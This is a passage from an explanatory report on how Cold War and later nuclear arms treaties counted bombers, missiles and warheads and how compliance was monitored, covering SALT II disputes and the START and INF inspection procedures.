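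The production promise was the only one outsiders could check by counting, and even that was difficult. The CIA produced *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR* because American intelligence analysts were concerned that the rate might have exceeded 30 a year. Even at the permitted rate, the Soviet Union could have built about 195 more Backfires between the signing and the treaty's planned expiry at the end of 1985, compared with the 156 heavy bombers it had declared. The treaty was right to leave the Backfire out if the Soviet description of the aircraft was accurate, but if the American fears were accurate, it missed more Soviet bombers than it counted.

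The exemption did not cover long-range cruise missiles. If the Soviet Union had equipped any Backfire for cruise missiles with a range over 600 km, the whole type would have counted as heavy bombers. Backfires not equipped for these missiles could then have been excluded from the count only if they had FRODs, because the weaker standard applied only to the bomber types named in 1979.

### START's categories and inspections

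START used a more exact test than what mission a bomber could perform. Under the definitions published by the U.S. Department of State, a type counted as a heavy bomber if any aircraft of that type had a range over 8,000 km or was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The treaty defined range as the distance an aircraft could fly without refuelling while carrying 7,500 kg of weapons. This gave both sides the same definition of range, but satellites still could not measure it directly.

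The negotiators therefore added a test of size. A bomber with a planform area (roughly the area of its outline from above) of more than 310 square metres counted as a heavy bomber even if its owner had not declared it as one. To exempt it, the owner had to satisfy the other side that it met neither criterion. Analysts could measure the outline from a photograph, and the owner, who knew the real range, had to supply the rest of the evidence.

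START exempted maritime aircraft as a class, whereas SALT II had exempted only the Tu-142. To qualify, a bomber had to be tested, equipped and configured exclusively for operations at sea, and it could not carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles. Its design also could not be essentially identical to that of a bomber that counted, which made it harder to exempt a bomber by renaming it.

Within each type, Article III of START required five groups of aircraft to be distinguishable from one another:

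- bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles
- bombers equipped for other nuclear weapons
- bombers equipped only for non-nuclear weapons
- training bombers
- former heavy bombers, which were unarmed tankers, reconnaissance aircraft or jamming aircraft

As in SALT II, if one aircraft of a type was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, all aircraft of that type counted as equipped for them, except those that were not equipped and could be distinguished from those that were. If nobody had ever tested such missiles from a type of aircraft, no aircraft of that type counted as carriers.

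START no longer had separate standards for functional and external differences. Two aircraft were distinguishable if these differences, taken together, set them apart. The differences had to be visible to national technical means or, if the inspecting side thought such observations might be inconclusive, during an inspection. Engineers could therefore distinguish an aircraft by changes underneath or inside it that satellites would have missed.

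Inspections also gave governments less reason to claim that the other side's weapons looked alike, as Gromyko had suspected the United States of doing with Soviet silos. Under START, a government that said it could not distinguish two bombers in satellite images got a closer look at them, but the other side's count did not automatically rise.

Conversions that raised the treaty total took effect sooner than conversions that lowered it. An ordinary nuclear bomber counted as a cruise missile carrier as soon as it left the workshop with the new equipment. A bomber converted into a tanker or a non-nuclear bomber kept its old status until inspectors had examined it or the 20-day inspection period had passed. During any delay, the total was therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

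The conversion had to meet requirements in a separate protocol, so the owner could not just declare a new role. A bomber could become non-nuclear only if its type had entered service at an air base more than ten years earlier. A state therefore could not introduce a new long-range bomber and keep part of the fleet out of the count by calling it non-nuclear.

Visible differences between nuclear and non-nuclear bombers have since become useful to people outside the two governments. *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bombers* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2024) is a visual guide to the 76 B-52Hs then in the active American fleet, written to help governments and citizens of countries that host the bombers tell which ones can deliver nuclear weapons.

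## Bomber warhead numbers set below real loads

START usually counted a missile as carrying at least as many warheads as it actually did, but for nuclear bombers the negotiators knowingly chose numbers below what the aircraft could carry. A country within the limit of 6,000 accountable warheads could therefore have thousands more weapons. New START took this further in 2010 by counting every nuclear bomber as one warhead.

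### Ten, eight and one

Article III of START, in the text published by the U.S. Department of State, set the warhead numbers for bombers. Article V capped how many long-range nuclear cruise missiles a bomber could be equipped for.

| Bomber | Counted as | Most long-range cruise missiles allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First 150 US cruise missile bombers | 10 each | 20 |
| First 180 Soviet cruise missile bombers | 8 each | 16 |
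| Cruise missile bombers beyond those thresholds | The number they were equipped for | 20 (US), 16 (Soviet) |
| Other nuclear bombers | 1 each | None |

Each bomber beyond the thresholds counted as the highest number of cruise missiles that any aircraft of its type and variant was equipped to carry. According to the US government commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists, some B-52Hs were equipped for 12 cruise missiles and others for 20. Any B-52H beyond the first 150 bombers would therefore count as 20, unless the United States declared the two versions as separate variants. An older B-52G would count as 12.

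The data for September 1990 fit these rules exactly. The Arms Control Association lists 189 American B-52s with cruise missiles, counted as 1,968 warheads. The first 150 counted as 1,500 warheads and the other 39 counted as 12 each, or 468, so those 39 were presumably B-52Gs. The United States could specify which bombers fell above the threshold. If it had named 39 B-52Hs instead, they would have counted as 780 and raised the total to 2,280. The Soviet Union had only 99 cruise missile bombers, which counted as 792 warheads.

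### How far real loads could exceed 6,000

The US commentary estimates that the rules could leave 1,500 American cruise missiles uncounted if 150 bombers carried 20 each but counted as carrying ten. The Soviet figure would be 1,440 if 180 bombers carried 16 each but counted as carrying eight. The commentary calls these numbers roughly comparable, but they exclude bombers without long-range cruise missiles, for which the undercount per aircraft was much larger.

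*Reductions in the US Strategic Nuclear Arsenal* (Mehuron 1992) gives full loads for the force the United States planned to have under START. The last column below shows how that force would count under the treaty's bomber rules, assuming the missiles would count at the loads shown.

| Planned US force | Weapons at full load | Accountable warheads |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs and submarine missiles | 4,856 | 4,856 |
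| 93 B-52H bombers | 1,860 | 930 |
| 95 B-1B bombers | 1,520 | 95 |
| 20 B-2 bombers | 320 | 20 |
| *Total* | *8,556* | *5,901* |

This force would have complied with the treaty while being able to carry 2,556 weapons (43 per cent) more than the limit. Nearly two-thirds of the uncounted weapons would have been on the B-1Bs and B-2s, each of which could carry 16 weapons but counted as one. Full loads are an upper estimate, since the Air Force may not have had a weapon for every place on every aircraft.

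With bombers included, the treaty total was no longer an upper bound on deployed warheads. By July 2009 it was still much too high for the United States, because the navy and air force had taken warheads off missiles that the treaty still counted at their old numbers. According to Pifer's *New START* (2010), the treaty attributed more than 5,900 warheads to the United States, which had deployed about 2,200.

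### Why bombers got a discount

The United States pushed for the discount. Pifer explains that bombers are slower than missiles, can be recalled, and have to get past air defences, which no treaty limited. Because bombers take hours to arrive, they are poorly suited to a surprise attack on silos. American negotiators had for decades sought lenient treatment for them, arguing that they were the least destabilising part of the force.

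On this reasoning, an attributed number reflects how dangerous a bomber's weapons are as well as how many it carries. Counting a B-52H with 20 cruise missiles as ten gave each cruise missile half the weight of a ballistic missile warhead. The 16 weapons on a B-1B together counted as one, perhaps because the aircraft had to fly much closer to its targets and was more likely to be shot down. The argument supports some discount for bombers but cannot show that these weights were right.

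The Soviet side objected that the basic rule undercounted American cruise missiles. The two governments compromised by counting each bomber beyond the first 150 by the number of missiles it was equipped to carry, so the United States could not keep adding B-52Hs that counted at half their load. The United States also gained more than the Soviet Union from the lowest number, one warhead per bomber. In 1990 it had 385 nuclear bombers that counted this way, and the Soviet Union had 63.

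Bomber weapons were also hard to monitor because crews normally kept them in storage. Counting them would have meant inspecting bunkers, but under START inspectors mostly had to establish each bomber's category. This was easier because bombers in different categories could not share a base, and storage areas for long-range cruise missiles had to be at least 100 km from the bases of bombers that did not carry them. The B-1 needed extra assurances, which the two delegations set out in letters, because it would have counted as at least ten warheads if equipped for these missiles.

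The negotiators could have chosen a stricter rule. An American proposal of November 1985 would have limited long-range cruise missiles on bombers directly, to 1,500. In June 1992, less than a year after START was signed, Presidents Bush and Yeltsin agreed to count nuclear bombers by the number of weapons they were "actually equipped to carry", according to the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1992). Their agreement became the basis of START II.

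### One warhead per bomber

Under New START's limit of 1,550 warheads, missiles counted at their actual loads. Bombers needed a different rule, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, because neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day. Counting actual loads would have given zero for every bomber, even though crews could fetch weapons from stores on or near the base. The negotiators agreed to count each bomber as one warhead. The analysis justifies the low number on the grounds that bombers are not fast first-strike weapons.

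Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists called this a "fake" counting rule in March 2010, shortly before the signing. He estimated that the United States had about 2,100 deployed strategic warheads, including bomber weapons, but would be counted as having 1,650, and that Russia had about 2,600 but would be counted as having 1,740. The rule would leave about 1,310 warheads uncounted, more than all the other nuclear-armed states possessed. The 36 bombers at Russia's Engels base would count as 36 weapons even if several hundred were stored there.

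US officials told Kristensen that they had wanted to count actual bomber weapons, but Russia refused because it did not want inspectors in its storage bunkers. He accepted that this might make an arbitrary number necessary, but asked why each bomber had to count as one warhead when START had used ten and a typical bomber could carry about 12.

Ford (2010), in *The "New START" Agreement*, calculated the effect of full bomber loads. The United States then had 44 nuclear-capable B-52s, able to carry 20 weapons each, and 16 B-2s, able to carry 16 each. Together they could carry 1,136 weapons but would count as 60 under the treaty. If the United States also used its remaining allowance of 1,490 for missile warheads, it could have 2,626 weapons available, more than the 2,200 allowed by the Moscow Treaty of 2002. Ford objected to the White House's claim of a one-third reduction, but the possible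 increase did not alarm him, and he cared more about transparency than about numerical limits.

The conservative Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* argued that the treaty did not restrict launchers for ICBMs carried by aircraft. A future aircraft armed with MIRVed ICBMs might still receive the bomber discount, though it would lack the slowness that justified the discount. This problem could not arise under START, which had banned ballistic missiles launched from aircraft against ground targets.

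### Overcount or undercount

Defenders of the rule replied that on an ordinary day it counted too many warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) argued that whether the rule counted too many or too few depended on what "deployed" meant. If 60 bombers had nothing on board, the rule would count 60 warheads too many. If weapons stored at active bomber bases were considered deployed, the same count would be far too low.

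The Center also argued that the United States would still have enough information about Russia's bombers, because satellites could track how many there were and 15 years of START inspections and data had shown what they could carry. This is a good answer to the fear of a hidden advantage, since an analyst can use the number of bombers and their capacity to work out the most they could deliver. But knowing that maximum does not limit it, and New START set no limit on how many weapons either country kept for its bombers.

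One difficulty with the argument that bombers are stabilising is that discounting their warheads can make room for more warheads on missiles. START partly avoided this by capping missile warheads at 4,900, so a country could use only some of the places saved by the discount for missiles. New START had no such sublimit. If its negotiators had kept START's count of ten warheads per bomber, 60 bombers would have used 600 of the 1,550 places and left 950 for missiles. Counted at one each, they left 1,490. The discount for slow bomber weapons therefore made room for up to 540 more warheads on fast missiles, an effect Kristensen had warned of in general terms.

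Ten would probably also have been a better estimate than one. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) cites an estimate of about 500 cruise missiles assigned to the 46 B-52s that were still nuclear-capable, or about 11 per aircraft. But the two governments could have disputed any number above one, because inspectors could not check it. With one per bomber, they only had to agree on the number of bombers.

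New START's warhead total added a count of bombers to a count of missile warheads. A B-52H with 20 cruise missiles stored in a nearby bunker counted the same as a retired bomber that had not yet been scrapped. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, 24 of the 111 American bombers listed as deployed in one data exchange were B-52Gs, a retired model that the Air Force was cutting up to remove from the count. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* pointed out that bombers accounted for only 76 of Russia's 1,537 warheads in the first data released under the treaty.

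### What each rule rewarded

A government that wants to lower its count will change whatever the rule measures. The table shows how the rules treated a B-52H equipped for 20 cruise missiles. The Moscow Treaty left each country to decide what counted as deployed, so its row describes American practice.

| Rule | The bomber counts as | How its owner could lower the count |
|---|---|---|
| START, first 150 bombers | 10 | Remove its cruise missile equipment or scrap it |
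| START, beyond 150 | 20 | Equip its variant for fewer missiles |
| Bush-Yeltsin agreement of 1992 | 20 | Equip it for fewer missiles |
| Moscow Treaty | Weapons on board, plus a share of those at its base | Move weapons to another site |
| New START | 1 | Remove its nuclear capability or scrap it |

START counted each of the first 150 US cruise missile bombers as ten warheads, even if it carried 20 missiles, so the United States gained nothing by loading fewer. By July 2001 it had cut its cruise missile B-52s from 189 to 116, so this rule covered all of them.

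Counting full capacity put much more pressure on the bomber force. The planned 93 B-52Hs, at 20 warheads each, would have used 1,860 of the 3,500 warheads allowed by the 1992 agreement. Mehuron shows a planned force with only 1,272 weapons on all nuclear bombers. The pressure would have grown under START III, a proposed treaty with a limit of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For Bombers, Does START Equal Stop?* said that the Air Force might have to give up B-52H capabilities, although it also valued the aircraft for conventional war.

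Under the Moscow Treaty, the United States counted weapons at bomber bases as deployed, which gave it an incentive to store them elsewhere. According to Kristensen, it moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles to central storage over about five years. New START removed that incentive, because weapons stored at a base no longer affected the total.

New START gave the United States a reason to have fewer nuclear bombers. Each deployed bomber counted as only one warhead toward the limit of 1,550, but it also counted toward the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Air Force removed nuclear capability from 41 B-52s, 30 of which were still in the active fleet when the treaty expired in February 2026. Scappatura and Tanter cite an Air Force estimate that restoring those 30 would cost about $4.5 million in total. The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load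 ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the service is prepared to do it if ordered. The fleet could then carry up to 600 more nuclear cruise missiles, which New START would have counted as 30 more warheads.

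## Rules that kept the count honest, and the disputes over them

SALT II's missile counts assumed that each silo held one missile, of a type the other side had watched in flight. A government could have undermined these counts without building new silos, by keeping spare missiles nearby, putting a much larger missile in an old silo, or passing off a new missile as a variant of an old one. The treaty had rules against all three. Several grew out of the two governments' private arguments over the 1972 agreement in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC).

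### One missile per silo

A limit on launchers restricts how many missiles a state can fire only if crews cannot reload the silos quickly. If the Soviet Union had kept a spare missile beside each of its 308 SS-18 silos and had a fast way to load it, it could have fired 6,160 warheads from launchers that seemed to hold 3,080.

Article IV, as the National Academies reproduce it, prohibited developing, testing or deploying systems for rapid reload, and storing missiles at launch sites beyond "normal deployment requirements", which meant one missile for each launcher. Across the wider deployment area, each side could keep only the extra missiles it needed for maintenance, training and replacement, though the treaty set no number. Satellites were well suited to checking these rules, since crews can hardly store or load an ICBM without large buildings, transporters and cranes. But the treaty did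 not limit spare missiles stored far from the silos, so a side could still reload, though slowly.

### How 15 per cent became 32

A larger missile can carry more warheads, so the 1972 agreement limited increases in silo dimensions to 10–15 per cent. It did not specify whether this meant depth, diameter or both. The choice matters because a cylinder's volume grows with the square of its diameter but only in proportion to its depth. According to minutes among his papers, Kissinger told the National Security Council on 5 March 1975 that the two sides had never fully defined the limit.

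| Change to the silo | Calculation | Increase in volume |
|---|---|---|
| 15% deeper | 1.15 | 15% |
| 15% wider | 1.15 × 1.15 | 32% |
| 15% deeper and 15% wider | 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 | 52% |

SALT II instead limited the increase in a silo's volume to 32 per cent. A state could deepen a silo, widen it or do both, but could not make it more than 32 per cent deeper or about 15 per cent wider. Without the depth limit, a state could have narrowed a silo and dug it far deeper to fit a long, thin missile. The increase was measured from the silo's size on 26 May 1972 or, for later silos, on the day they became operational, so a state could not claim a fresh 32 per cent after each rebuilding. Analysts could check the work by measuring silos in satellite photographs.

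The SS-19 had already shown that silo size was a weak proxy for missile size. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) puts the missile's volume at about 100 cubic metres, against 69 for the SS-11 it was replacing. Yet Carl Duckett of the CIA told Ford at the March meeting that some of the silos had become deeper but narrower, so their volume had fallen. Soviet engineers had made better use of the space. Kissinger said the United States could do the same with the MX, because American silos had even more spare room.

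The United States complained to the SCC anyway. On the last day of the 1972 talks, its delegation had announced that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the SS-11 as "heavy", and the agreement prohibited converting silos for light missiles to hold heavy ones. The Soviet delegation had rejected that definition, and Kissinger concluded that the SS-19 was legal. Schlesinger found it ironic that an American missile of the same size would have violated the American statement, while the Soviet missile did not because Moscow had never accepted it.

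SALT II ended the argument by defining a heavy ICBM as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the SS-19. Analysts could not determine either weight from photographs, so they had to estimate both from flight tests.

### New missiles under old names

A missile's classification and maximum number of warheads depended on its type, so a state could gain a great deal by describing a new missile as an old one. SALT II allowed each side just one new type of ICBM, which had to be light. A missile was new if it differed from existing types in its number of stages, in whether any stage used liquid or solid propellant, or by more than 5 per cent in length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. START later allowed much larger changes before a missile counted as new.

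An exception covered missiles that became lighter because they carried fewer reentry vehicles or decoys and correspondingly less fuel. Another rule prevented a state from developing two missiles under the name of the one new type it was permitted. The new type's dimensions and weights became fixed, within 5 per cent, at the same point in testing as its maximum number of warheads. In the last 12 launches before that point, no measurement could vary by more than 10 per cent between flights.

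Photographs could help analysts work out a missile's length and diameter. For the weights, they relied heavily on telemetry from test flights, which shows things like how fast a missile accelerates and burns fuel. Telemetry could also help them count the manoeuvres a missile made to release warheads. If the Soviet Union encrypted it, several of the treaty's limits would be much harder to check.

A common understanding let each side encrypt its telemetry except where "such denial impedes" verification of the treaty, and it did not list the data that had to stay readable. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner on the SCC from 1973 to 1976, defended this vagueness at a secret hearing in September 1979. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) records his argument that a precise rule can invite the other side to design around it. A list of channels would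 also have shown Moscow which signals the United States needed and could intercept.

Graybeal expected telemetry to be one of the most sensitive subjects under SALT II. To prove that an encrypted channel mattered, American officials would have had to explain how they estimated a missile's weight without it. If they made a vaguer complaint, Soviet officials could reply that the channel had nothing to do with the treaty.

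### The missing third stage

The Soviet Union also promised not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, a single-warhead ICBM. The concern was mostly about the SS-20, a shorter-range missile whose mobile launchers SALT II did not count. According to the Heritage Foundation, the SS-20 used the first two stages of the SS-16. The Soviet Union might therefore have turned uncounted missiles into ICBMs by adding stockpiled third stages. The ban covered production of the SS-16's third stage, its reentry vehicle and the device for targeting that vehicle.

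The State Department said in July 1979 that it was confident of detecting the long-range flight tests a modified SS-20 would need. This was less reassuring about the SS-16, which had already been flight-tested. Satellites also could not show whether third stages were being made inside a factory. A separate rule prohibited converting launchers of shorter-range missiles into ICBM launchers or testing them for that use. If the United States had seen even one SS-20 launcher fire an ICBM, every launcher of that type would have counted as an ICBM launcher.

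Critics thought the SS-20 might be able to reach intercontinental range without a third stage. According to the Heritage Foundation, the Soviet Union had encrypted its test data, and American analysts who later decoded some of it believed the missile had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. Replacing the ballast with fuel would have given it intercontinental range. The State Department replied that it had no evidence of any such change. From its likely bases, the SS-20 could reach the Aleutian Islands and western Alaska but not the 48 contiguous states.

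The department also rejected the charge that encryption had violated the 1972 agreement, because the encryption had not impeded verification of that agreement. This argument is persuasive, since the 1972 limits applied mainly to launchers, which satellites could count without telemetry. The same encryption could have violated SALT II, which limited weights and warheads.

### Complaints in private

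The SCC first met in Geneva in 1973 and convened at least twice a year. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers, and neither commissioner was supposed to publish the proceedings without the other's consent. In the United States, an interagency group studied intelligence that raised suspicions, and the president decided whether to raise the matter. By September 1979 the United States had raised eight questions, several of them about missile defences.

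One of the most serious disputes over the launcher count was about silos that American analysts called III-X. In 1973 the analysts noticed that the Soviet Union was building silos of an unfamiliar design at its missile fields, although the 1972 agreement prohibited new ICBM silos. The unfamiliar silos had quick-opening doors like those of missile silos. William Colby of the CIA told President Ford in March 1975 that there would be about 150 of them if each group of missile silos got one, and that crews could strip one out and install a missile in six months. If all 150 had received six-warhead SS-19s, the count would have missed 900 warheads.

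Soviet officials answered that the silos were launch control centres and that American satellites could confirm this. The United States asked them to destroy the old control centres and fit doors that opened more slowly. Most of the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. The silos had the communication lines of a control centre, and General Brown pointed out that the tunnels, underground buildings and electronics would have been a very expensive disguise. Duckett said the CIA had always believed they were control centres.

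In early 1977 the United States concluded that the silos were used for launch control and closed the question. The Heritage Foundation objected that the State Department had not said whether the old launch-control centres were gone. If they were still working, the new silos might be free for missiles. Colby had admitted that no one could prove what the silos would hold in future. Ford had asked whether satellites would detect six months of conversion work, but Colby and Duckett's replies are still censored.

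The clearest Soviet breach was missing a deadline for retiring old launchers. Under the 1972 agreement, the Soviet Union had to retire them as new missile submarines went to sea, and procedures agreed in the SCC gave it four months. It had to disable old silos thoroughly enough that restoring one would take at least as long as building a new one. In early 1976, 41 launchers were late. The Soviet side admitted this before the United States raised it, promised to finish by 1 June and agreed to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until then.

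Graybeal called this the only clear violation he knew of, and it broke the procedures rather than the limits. Raymond McCrory of the CIA said there was no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had too many working launchers. The State Department reported that Moscow had kept both promises, but the columnist Jack Anderson, citing intelligence agencies' findings, wrote that the work was not finished until October. In an earlier exchange, the Soviet declaration was more accurate than the American estimate. Analysts had expected Moscow to report six new submarine launchers above 740, the level beyond which it had to retire an older launcher for each new one. Moscow reported 23, and the analysts then confirmed that number.

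Each side complained about the other's concealment. During 1974 American analysts saw more nets, canvas and sheds at Soviet test ranges, shipyards and factories. They also saw a dummy rubber submarine, which they recognised because it had bent. By early 1975 the concealment had stopped increasing. In 1977 a large net appeared over a test silo, and the Soviet side removed it while maintaining that the agreement did not apply there.

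Soviet officials complained about prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet that the US Air Force put over Minuteman silos during modernisation. The United States explained that the shelters kept out the weather. It cut their size by almost half in 1977, but Soviet officials said they still blocked the view from Soviet satellites. In November 1978 Soviet negotiators also raised the problem of the identical Minuteman silos, as American officials had feared in 1975, and said that the shelters made it worse. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979 to help settle the matter, and SALT II banned silo shelters that impeded verification.

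The Soviets also asked about 177 American silos for obsolete Atlas and Titan missiles. The government had sold some of them, and Senator Church said one in Idaho stored pesticides. Graybeal doubted that Moscow was really worried, since its officials could read county records or walk up to the silos. He thought the Soviets raised the issue partly to match American complaints with their own. SALT II exempted all 177 by name.

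### How much detection was enough

The Senate's hearings on SALT II focused largely on whether the United States could verify compliance. In early 1978 the Carter administration had conceded that some cheating might escape notice, but it argued that the United States would discover, in time to respond, any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance. This standard was called "adequate" verification.

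People often confuse monitoring with verification. Monitoring means collecting evidence about what the other side is doing, and intelligence agencies can say how well they do it. Verification also involves judging whether an activity breaks the treaty and whether the remaining uncertainty is tolerable. Graybeal told senators that how much uncertainty is tolerable depends partly on what one thinks deters an attack. Someone who believes a small surviving force is enough can accept looser monitoring than someone who worries about the exact balance.

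Malcolm Toon, the ambassador in Moscow, had refused to endorse the treaty until he knew how the recent loss of American monitoring sites in Iran would affect verification. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979) records his testimony that, after intelligence briefings, he believed no militarily significant violation, meaning one that could affect the strategic balance, could escape detection.

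Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, was more guarded. In a letter of 1 August 1979, he wrote that his agencies could monitor most provisions well enough to be confident that the Soviet Union could not gain a substantial strategic advantage by cheating. For the few others, he expected Soviet leaders to find the risk unattractive. This second judgement relied on Soviet caution rather than American monitoring, and the public letter did not name the provisions it covered.

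Critics feared that small breaches might add up. The Heritage Foundation accepted that Moscow was unlikely to hide 150 new missiles, but it thought the late dismantling showed a willingness to take small advantages wherever American attention slackened. It also thought that a treaty that could admittedly be evaded in part would have trouble in the Senate. Supporters could reply that without a treaty, the United States would still have had to watch Soviet missiles, but with no ban on interference or concealment.

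Senator Glenn worried that an administration that had worked so hard to sell the treaty would be slow to accuse Moscow of breaking it, even after detecting a violation. Graybeal disagreed, because he thought an unanswered suspicion would harm the treaty more than an early complaint. Senator Muskie added that, because of secrecy, specific public accusations did not get specific answers. Melvin Laird, a former secretary of defense, had written in *Reader's Digest* that Soviet violations were flagrant. Graybeal thought Laird had stretched the facts, but most of the evidence was classified.

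According to the State Department's published minutes, Schlesinger wanted the administration to say plainly in 1975 that "there are verification problems, but we can handle them". The SCC's record up to 1979 broadly supports him on silos, which take months to build or convert. It supports him less on throw-weight and stored components, because a state can change these out of sight and the 1972 agreement did not limit them.

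### The SS-25 and the decision of 1986

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Senate did not ratify SALT II, but both governments said they would respect it. The 5 per cent rule faced its hardest test in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union declared the ten-warhead SS-24 as its one new ICBM and then introduced a second missile, the single-warhead SS-25.

Moscow said the SS-25 was a modernised SS-13, a silo-based missile of the 1960s. The United States replied that it was more than 5 per cent larger and had twice the throw-weight, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *RT-2PM*. If the American figures were right, the SS-25 was a second new type and therefore prohibited. The United States could easily detect the missile, but the dispute was over its weight and that of the SS-13, and SALT II had not required either side to declare such figures.

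Later data mostly support the American case. When the two governments exchanged figures for START, they listed the SS-13 and SS-25 as separate types, with throw-weights of 600 kg and 1,000 kg. The increase of two-thirds is less than the doubling Washington had alleged but far more than 5 per cent. START had its own definition of throw-weight, so the comparison is not exact, but only a very large difference in definitions could bring the increase down to 5 per cent.

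President Reagan took a much harsher view of the Soviet record than Graybeal had. His December 1985 report, quoted in Schneider's *Confirmation of Russian Violation and Circumvention of the INF Treaty* (2026), accused the Soviet Union of violating its legal commitments. In 1986 Reagan ended the US policy of observing SALT II. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022) lists his reasons as the SS-25, the encryption of telemetry and an excessive number of Soviet missiles and bombers.

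The encryption charge depended on what the United States needed to read, which the treaty deliberately did not specify. The charge about numbers had a legal difficulty, because the treaty's reductions were to begin when it entered into force, and it never did. Its planned term had in any case ended on 31 December 1985. The SCC could discuss all three complaints but not rule on them, because it consisted of an American and a Soviet delegation and had no procedure for settling disagreements between the two.

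## From agreed numbers to inspected warheads

Under SALT, a government that doubted the other's account of its silos could study more photographs or complain in the Standing Consultative Commission, but it could not inspect the silos itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and let each side send inspectors to the other's bases. One of the inspectors' tasks concerned the SS-25, the ICBM whose weight the two governments had argued about under SALT II.

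### Counting warheads through a canister wall

The treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-20s, which carried three warheads each. The Soviets could keep the single-warhead SS-25, whose range of 10,500 km put it outside the treaty, and they planned to station SS-25s at some former SS-20 bases. In the field the SS-25 stayed inside a sealed canister on its launch vehicle, and American negotiators worried that the canister might hide an SS-20. They argued that only the number of warheads distinguished the two systems.

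The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains how inspectors checked that number from outside the canister. A nuclear warhead emits fast neutrons, some of which pass through the canister, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base and measured each type of missile in its canister. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings on the spot, and the readings became the benchmarks for later inspections.

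At a converted base, inspectors set up their detector outside each canister and compared the reading with the benchmark. If the two differed by no more than 50 per cent, both sides accepted that the missile was not banned. If they differed by more, the host had to open the canister. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could then pick one canister at random and have it opened.

The wide tolerance was reasonable. If three similar warheads gave off three times as many neutrons as one, an SS-20 would exceed the SS-25 benchmark by 200 per cent, far outside the margin. The real ratio depended on the design and position of the warheads. A cheat could presumably have passed the test by leaving only one warhead on an SS-20, but the random opening guarded against this by letting inspectors see the missile itself.

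SALT II had used the type of missile to infer how many warheads it carried, whereas INF inspectors used the warheads to infer the type of missile. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, describes this as the only verification measure in the INF Treaty that dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons. Both sides used their full quota of 60 short-notice inspections in the first three years, and by the end of May 1991 they had eliminated all their declared missiles.

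### Inside a START inspection

START, in force from December 1994, kept the attributed numbers but let inspectors test them on individual missiles. The procedure for a reentry vehicle inspection is in an annex to the treaty's inspection protocol, published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects*. For a missile in a silo, with the viewing done elsewhere on the base, it went as follows:

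1. The inspectors arrived at short notice and their leader chose a silo. They checked its coordinates with a satellite receiver to make sure that the escorts had brought them to the right one. Once they had designated a missile, the base could not remove any RV from it.
2. They stood within 50 metres of the silo and watched its upper edge from the moment the door opened. Escorts had to satisfy them that no vehicle or container leaving the area held an RV.
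3. The crew lifted off the front section, the part of the missile that holds the RVs. Two inspectors could look into the silo for up to one minute to confirm that nothing had stayed behind. The team searched the transport vehicle before loading and after unloading, and kept it in sight on the way.
4. The inspectors searched the viewing room, then watched or sealed its exits. Inside, the crew removed the shroud, the missile's protective nose covering, and put covers over the RVs. Inspectors could measure hard covers beforehand.
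5. The inspectors viewed the front section for up to 15 minutes from no more than five metres away and counted the RVs.
6. Finally they could look under the removed shroud and around the room for any RV that the crew had taken off.

The count itself was simple. Most of these steps were there to stop the inspected side from removing an extra RV after the missile was chosen and before the RVs were counted.

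Some objects on a front section, such as decoys, are not RVs. The host had to demonstrate this to the inspectors' satisfaction. A September 1995 joint statement, in the US State Department's *JCIC Joint Statements*, allowed the host to use a neutron detector to show that such an object was not nuclear. The INF Treaty had given the inspecting side the right to take neutron readings, but under START the host decided whether to take one, and the reading could only clear an object of suspicion.

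### Why the test was "no more than"

Inspectors had to confirm that the missile carried no more RVs than the number attributed to its type. A Minuteman III, counted as three warheads, would pass with one RV or three but fail with four.

The treaty total could be too low only if a missile carried more RVs than the number attributed to it. Carrying fewer broke no rule, and finding such a missile did not reduce its owner's count.

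The test also let each side keep some secrets. The covers had to let inspectors rule out a fourth RV on a Minuteman III, but the protocol did not require them to show whether there were two or three. A navy or air force could therefore vary the loads on its missiles without revealing them. Inspectors could also spend years confirming that missiles stayed within the ceiling for each type without learning the real total. By 2009 the treaty attributed more than twice as many warheads to the United States as the country had deployed.

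### Data, factories and telemetry

Reentry vehicle inspections were one of 12 types of on-site inspection listed in the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of the protocol. They depended on a large exchange of data. Each side declared how many missiles, launchers and bombers it had and where they were, then notified the other of changes, movements, eliminations and flight tests. Baseline inspections checked the first declaration, and later inspections checked the updates.

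In the 1970s American analysts made their own estimates of Soviet forces and could be wrong by a dozen or more launchers without anyone having lied. But once a state had declared exactly what was at each base, a single undeclared missile was evidence of a violation, even if nobody knew the true total.

Inspectors could also use marks far too small for a satellite to see. Both sides kept training models of missiles, which did not count, and the joint statements specify how to recognise them. A training model of the MX had a hole at least 25 mm wide drilled through the first-stage casing and into the inert propellant.

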